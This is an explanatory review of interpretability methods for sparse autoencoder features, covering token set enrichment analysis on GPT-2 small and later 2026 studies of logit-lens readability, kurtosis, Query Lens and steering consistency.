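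Tokens are not independent, because similar tokens have similar vectors in the unembedding matrix. Almost any direction will therefore tend to rank similar tokens near each other, so a list of them can get a high score from an unrelated feature. Subramanian and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by shuffling which tissue samples count as diseased, which preserves the relationships between genes. They warn that shuffling the genes themselves can produce false positives.

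TSEA has no samples to shuffle, because each feature is a single direction. One could instead score thousands of random directions in the residual stream against the same list. This would keep the relationships between tokens and show how high the list scores when the direction means nothing.

Random directions might also explain why some lists scored higher overall than others. Bloom became more confident that list size was not the reason, because base-form verbs scored lower than even smaller verb lists. He suggested that tokenization might be responsible. In the table above, the averages for random directions differ by only a few hundredths, which also suggests that size matters little. GSEA divides each score by the average score from shuffled data, and doing the same with random directions would make lists easier to compare.

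Bloom and Lin say in the main text that they left out these steps because such rigour isn't appropriate at this stage. In the appendix they add that they were short of time, and that anyone using TSEA at scale should estimate the false discovery rate. Bloom would rather study the messiness in the case studies than work hard to get very significant results. That seems reasonable for these five features, because Bloom inspected each one, and the mistakes were about overlapping lists and what a feature does, which p-values would not have revealed. The argument doesn't extend to labelling thousands of features automatically, because nobody would look at most of the results.

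### Better lists, cost and later use

According to Bloom and Lin, the method's main limitation is that someone has to guess the lists in advance. Biologists had been compiling gene sets for years, and GSEA's first public catalogue contained 1,325 of them. The reposted notebook adds some lists to those in the case studies, including years by decade and positive and negative words, but the collection is still small.

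Bloom suggests two ways to get more lists of tokens. One is to ask a language model to look through the tokens that features promote and write down the groups it finds. The other is to use the SAE for layer 0, whose input is the token embeddings and position information before any layer has changed them. Some of this SAE's features correspond to different groups of digits.

Bloom also thinks that feature 18206's score would be higher with a more complete list of girls' names. With equal steps, the gain would be small. Even if 300 missing names were all at the very top of the ranking, leaving them out would lower the score by only about 0.006, because each is one of nearly 50,000 unlisted tokens. Including wrong tokens in a TSEA list distorts the score much more than missing some of the right ones. If one in twenty tokens on the "-ing" list were a word like " Viking" near the bottom of the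 ranking, the score would fall by about 0.05.

Bloom expects TSEA to take fewer resources than automated labelling, even with many lists, but did not measure what either requires. This is plausible for the computing, since testing every layer 8 feature against 1,325 lists would take about 1.6 trillion additions, less than twice the number of multiply-and-add steps needed to compute the logit weights. Most of the work would probably be in making the lists and checking the results. Bloom doesn't see TSEA as a complete replacement for automated labelling, and suggests giving its results to the labelling model as extra evidence, much as EleutherAI later did with lists of promoted tokens.

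The test needs only a ranking and a list, so Bloom also proposes ranking features instead of tokens. That might help with features that work mainly through later layers, but researchers would first need to know which groups of features are meaningful.

The code for TSEA became part of Decode Research's *SAELens*, an open-source library for training and analysing SAEs. The library's documentation still lists the post's tutorial. Few other researchers appear to have adopted TSEA under that name. The closest later example is *SAEs on AIDO.Cell*, a blog post from April 2026 that uses gene set enrichment to interpret SAE features from a model of cells. It matches individual features to processes such as aerobic respiration and the response to viruses.

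## Later tests: larger surveys and interventions

Bloom and Lin left open how many features have readable logit weights, whether high kurtosis indicates a clear meaning, and how much the logit lens misses by ignoring later layers. Several papers from 2026 address these questions, mostly with other models, other SAEs or individual neurons.

### How many features have readable logit weights?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed logit weights for SAE features at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They cite the post for showing that many features promote or suppress specific tokens, and set out to measure how common such features are. They call a feature semantic if it passes three tests:

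- Its ten highest-weighted tokens have similar spellings, judged by how many single-character edits turn one into another.
- The same ten tokens have similar vectors in the model.
- Its effect is concentrated on a few of its top 100 tokens, which gives those weights a low entropy.

Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama.

These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. None of the metrics had a natural cut-off, so Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and applied it to all the others. By construction, half of the features in that layer pass each test. If the three metrics were unrelated, an eighth would pass all three, and if they ranked the features identically, half would. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlations between the metrics average between 0.53 and 0.69. With roughly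 normal distributions, this implies that a little under 30% would pass in that layer, however readable the features are. Setting the thresholds at other percentiles changes the averages a lot:

| Threshold percentile | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (lenient) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 50th (used in the paper) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th (strict) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

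The survey therefore can't establish whether a tenth or half of features are readable. It is better evidence of how readability changes with depth, because the pattern across layers stayed almost the same at every threshold. In both Gemma models, the share of readable features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer.

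Tied embeddings probably explain this difference. Gemma-2 and GPT-2 have them, but Llama-3.1-8B does not. Liu and Deng also multiplied each feature's encoder direction by the embedding matrix to find which input tokens activate the feature. On this measure, many features in Llama's early layers passed the three tests, but almost none did in layers after the first third of the model. Llama's early features seem to detect input tokens, and its late features seem to promote possible next tokens. With tied embeddings, both kinds can have readable logit weights, which would account for the high share in Gemma's first layers.

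Bloom suspected the same ambiguity in feature 18206, which promotes girls' names but often activates on a name the model has just read. If GPT-2 small changes with depth as Llama does, such features should be uncommon at layer 8, two-thirds of the way through the model, but feature 18206 suggests that they still occur there.

Liu and Deng selected their metrics from 23 candidates. The appendix that defines them doesn't include skewness or kurtosis, so the survey isn't a direct test of Bloom and Lin's statistics. The closest candidate is the root mean square of the logit weights, which equals the standard deviation when their mean is zero.

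The survey also can't show how many features belong to each of the post's four types. Its tests suit features that promote a few related tokens, as local context and prediction features do. A partition feature would probably fail, even if its effect were clear. The top tokens of feature 4467, for example, are lower case and lack a leading space, but have little else in common. Two of the unused candidates measure these properties, but only among the top tokens. The tests also ignore the lowest weights, so they would miss the tokens that a suppression feature acts on.

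### Switching readable features off

To check whether the logit weights correspond to real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama. For each feature, they took the passage that activates it most, cut the passage off where the activation peaks, and set the activation to zero. Then they measured how much this changed the logit of the feature's highest-weighted token. As a control, they ablated a feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of about the same length, but failed all three tests.

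The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits, while the comparison feature's never exceeded 0.13. A change of 0.8 logits changes that token's odds relative to an unaffected token by a factor of 2.2, and a change of 7.1 logits changes them by a factor of about 1,200. In Gemma, the effects were by far the largest in the last layers tested.

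The comparison is less demanding than it appears, because the comparison feature has no particular reason to affect the semantic feature's top token. It also only has to be active, whereas the semantic feature is at its peak, so the two ablations may remove vectors of very different sizes. Because Liu and Deng report absolute changes, the results don't confirm that removing a feature lowered the token's logit, as expected from its weights. The size of the effects is more convincing than the win rate, and shows that these features matter for the tokens ranked highest by their logit weights, at least in the text that activates them most.

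Features that fail the tests may still have a clear function. Liu and Deng calculated how each feature would direct attention in the next layer if it could attend to every feature in the dictionary. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features sent over 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one attention head, compared with 10% in Llama. In at least 93% of pairs, ablating such a feature changed the attention pattern more than ablating a comparison feature did. In most layers of the Gemma models, semantic features were less involved in attention than other features. This supports the idea that some features with noisy logit weights mainly provide information to later layers.

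### Does high kurtosis mean a single concept?

High kurtosis indicates that a feature acts strongly on a few tokens, but those tokens need not be related. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) examined whether neurons linked to single concepts have higher kurtosis than other neurons. They took neurons that Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had linked to single concepts in the language models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2 and 95% in OLMo.

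Some of this association may be circular, because the concept neurons are known for promoting clearly related tokens, and neurons that do so are likely to have high kurtosis. Ablating these neurons also makes the model worse at producing knowledge about their concepts, which is separate evidence that they matter.

The result doesn't show that most neurons with high kurtosis represent one concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 neurons are concept neurons. A threshold at the 90th percentile of the other neurons would select 50 of the 100, but also 990 others. Some of the 990 might have clear meanings that nobody has catalogued, but the percentiles alone don't show how many.

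Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to take apart neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Their method, ROTATE, assumes that such a neuron's weight vector w is a mixture of directions that each have high kurtosis. It searches for a vector v of the same length that minimizes

`loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's logit weights) + (1 − cosine similarity of v and w)`

Kurtosis here means excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. The first term rewards directions that act strongly on a few tokens, and the second keeps v close to the original neuron. After finding a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme weights so that the next search has to find a different one. It repeats this up to 50 times. Like Bloom and Lin's calculations, ROTATE needs no text.

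To test the directions, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one, then write 40 passages that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The corresponding neuron was significantly more active on the fitting passages for 46% to 71% of ROTATE's directions, depending on the model and layer, compared with 34% to 49% for the better of two SAE baselines. In a second test, a language model had to choose which of five descriptions explained why a neuron was active in a passage. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model was right 49% to 60% of the time with ROTATE's descriptions and 41% to 49% with those from the better SAE baseline.

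This result doesn't show that SAE features are worse than ROTATE's directions in general, because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, while this test used the features most aligned with a neuron's weights as that neuron's components. FastICA, an older algorithm with a similar search procedure, scored no better than chance, so maximizing kurtosis isn't sufficient on its own.

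ROTATE also showed that kurtosis can mislead. Its search often ended at glitch tokens, which the model has barely learned and whose vectors have extreme lengths, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude them. Such tokens could also give an SAE feature high kurtosis and make it look like one of Bloom and Lin's local context features. It would be worth checking for them before using kurtosis to sort a dictionary.

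Promoted tokens can also improve descriptions without such a search. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, combined the tokens a feature promotes with the passages that activate it. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, two of whom worked on both papers, this gave better descriptions than either source alone. Bloom had proposed something similar, giving TSEA results to the labelling model. On Llama-3.1-8B neurons, ROTATE's descriptions beat descriptions that combined the two sources in most settings, but the two methods nearly tied on the passages that activated the neurons most.

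### How much the direct effect misses

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) tested the logit lens on GPT-2 small itself, but with a different SAE, an OpenAI dictionary with about 32,000 features per layer. It sampled 100 features from each of the twelve layers.

Their test uses steering, which means setting a feature's activation to a chosen value and observing how the model's predictions change. They gave the model 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and activated the feature strongly enough to change the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. They ranked all tokens by probability with and without steering and picked the 25 that rose furthest on average. A method's output score is the share of these 25 tokens that are also among its 25 predicted tokens.

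| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

Bloom and Lin had suggested trying the tuned lens, which adds a linear map for each layer, trained to turn that layer's residual stream into something close to the final one. The tuned lens didn't improve on the logit lens in any of the four models. Lee and colleagues think this is because the map is trained on whole residual stream vectors, which combine many features, so it doesn't transfer well to a single feature's direction.

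Query Lens accounts for later layers explicitly. For a feature at layer l of a model whose last layer is L, it computes

`W_U · (I + J_L) · … · (I + J_(l+1)) · W_dec[feature]`

Each matrix J describes how a small change in the residual stream affects what a later layer adds to it. The full version has separate matrices for attention and the MLP. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the feature's direction unchanged. If every J is set to zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

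In the toy case from the first section, the feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the later layer responds by writing (−0.8, 0) per unit of activation. The sum is (0, 0.6), which correctly gives " cat" and " ran" the same weight of 0.6. The J matrices depend on the model's input, so Lee and colleagues needed about 33,000 tokens of sample text. Including the later layers made some features readable. In a plain-language summary of *Query Lens*, they describe one that had seemed to promote random symbols but turned out to be about food.

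### Why the scores are so low

With a score of 12.6%, the logit lens identifies about three of the 25 tokens, roughly 250 times as many as random guessing would. The score is still low, and Query Lens identifies less than one more token.

This is partly due to the test, which measures how far tokens rise in the ranking. A token already in 100th place can rise by only 99 places, while an unlikely one can rise by thousands, so a feature that mainly promotes likely tokens could score badly even if its logit weights were accurate. Partition features are also at a disadvantage because they raise thousands of tokens by similar amounts, which makes it almost arbitrary which 25 rise furthest. The output score therefore doesn't estimate how many features the logit lens explains correctly.

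The other reason is distance from the output. In a separate comparison on Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, Lee and colleagues also tried a simpler version of Query Lens. This version includes each later component's response to the feature, but not the further responses those cause.

| Layer | Logit lens | Simpler version | Full Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
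| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The logit lens finds almost nothing in the early layers, but close to the output it is the best of the three methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how much the indirect effects vary between texts. At layer 7, this variation accounts for 89% of the average squared size of the effect that Query Lens computes, so no single list of tokens could describe the effect well. At layer 22, it accounts for 20%.

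At layer 17, the logit lens is only two percentage points behind the best method. That layer is about as deep in this model as Bloom and Lin's layer 8 is in GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, their arbitrary choice of layer was fairly good, and applying their method to the first half of GPT-2 small would be much riskier.

Lee and colleagues also collected the tokens on which each feature is most active. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens list contained 11.7% of them, almost the same as its score for promoted tokens. The two scores use different sets of tokens, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a list of top logit weights seems to describe what activates a GPT-2 feature about as well as what the feature promotes. Tied embeddings are an obvious possible explanation, but they may not be the whole explanation, because including the later layers raised the overlap to 26%. Some features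 may also make the model more likely to repeat a word it has just read.

### Does a feature have the same effect everywhere?

If a feature's logit weights fully described its effect on the logits, steering the feature would change the logits in the same direction in every text. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured this consistency for features in four models, including features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Duan added one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of many passages, then computed the cosine similarity between each change in the logits and the feature's average change.

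Duan aimed to predict which features would steer cleanly. The table shows the average consistency for the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest, and how many layers follow them.

| Model | Later layers | Predicted clean | Predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

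Consistency is much lower in the two models with many later layers, which is expected if those layers respond differently in each text. The models also differ in other ways, and a one-unit change may be very small in the larger ones, so the comparison is suggestive at best. For GPT-2 small, the result implies that a fixed list of logit weights can describe a substantial part, but not all, of a layer 8 feature's effect.

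Duan also measured side effects by counting how many features in a later SAE changed noticeably. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor of this count was the overall size of the logit weights, which is close to the standard deviation that Bloom and Lin used. The correlations were 0.39 and 0.46. But a feature with larger weights probably has a larger effect on everything, and the count doesn't adjust for that. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of other features, with a correlation of 0.47. Skewness and kurtosis are not among the strongest predictors Duan reports for any model.

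Logit weights can miss a large effect even when no later layers follow. Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron that makes GPT-2 medium less certain, but its logit weights don't show this effect. Such neurons, called entropy neurons, act through the final normalization, which Lee and colleagues leave out of their formula for simplicity. Their steering test would probably miss these neurons too, because shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Finding an SAE feature of this kind would require measuring how much the probabilities change, as well as which tokens rise.
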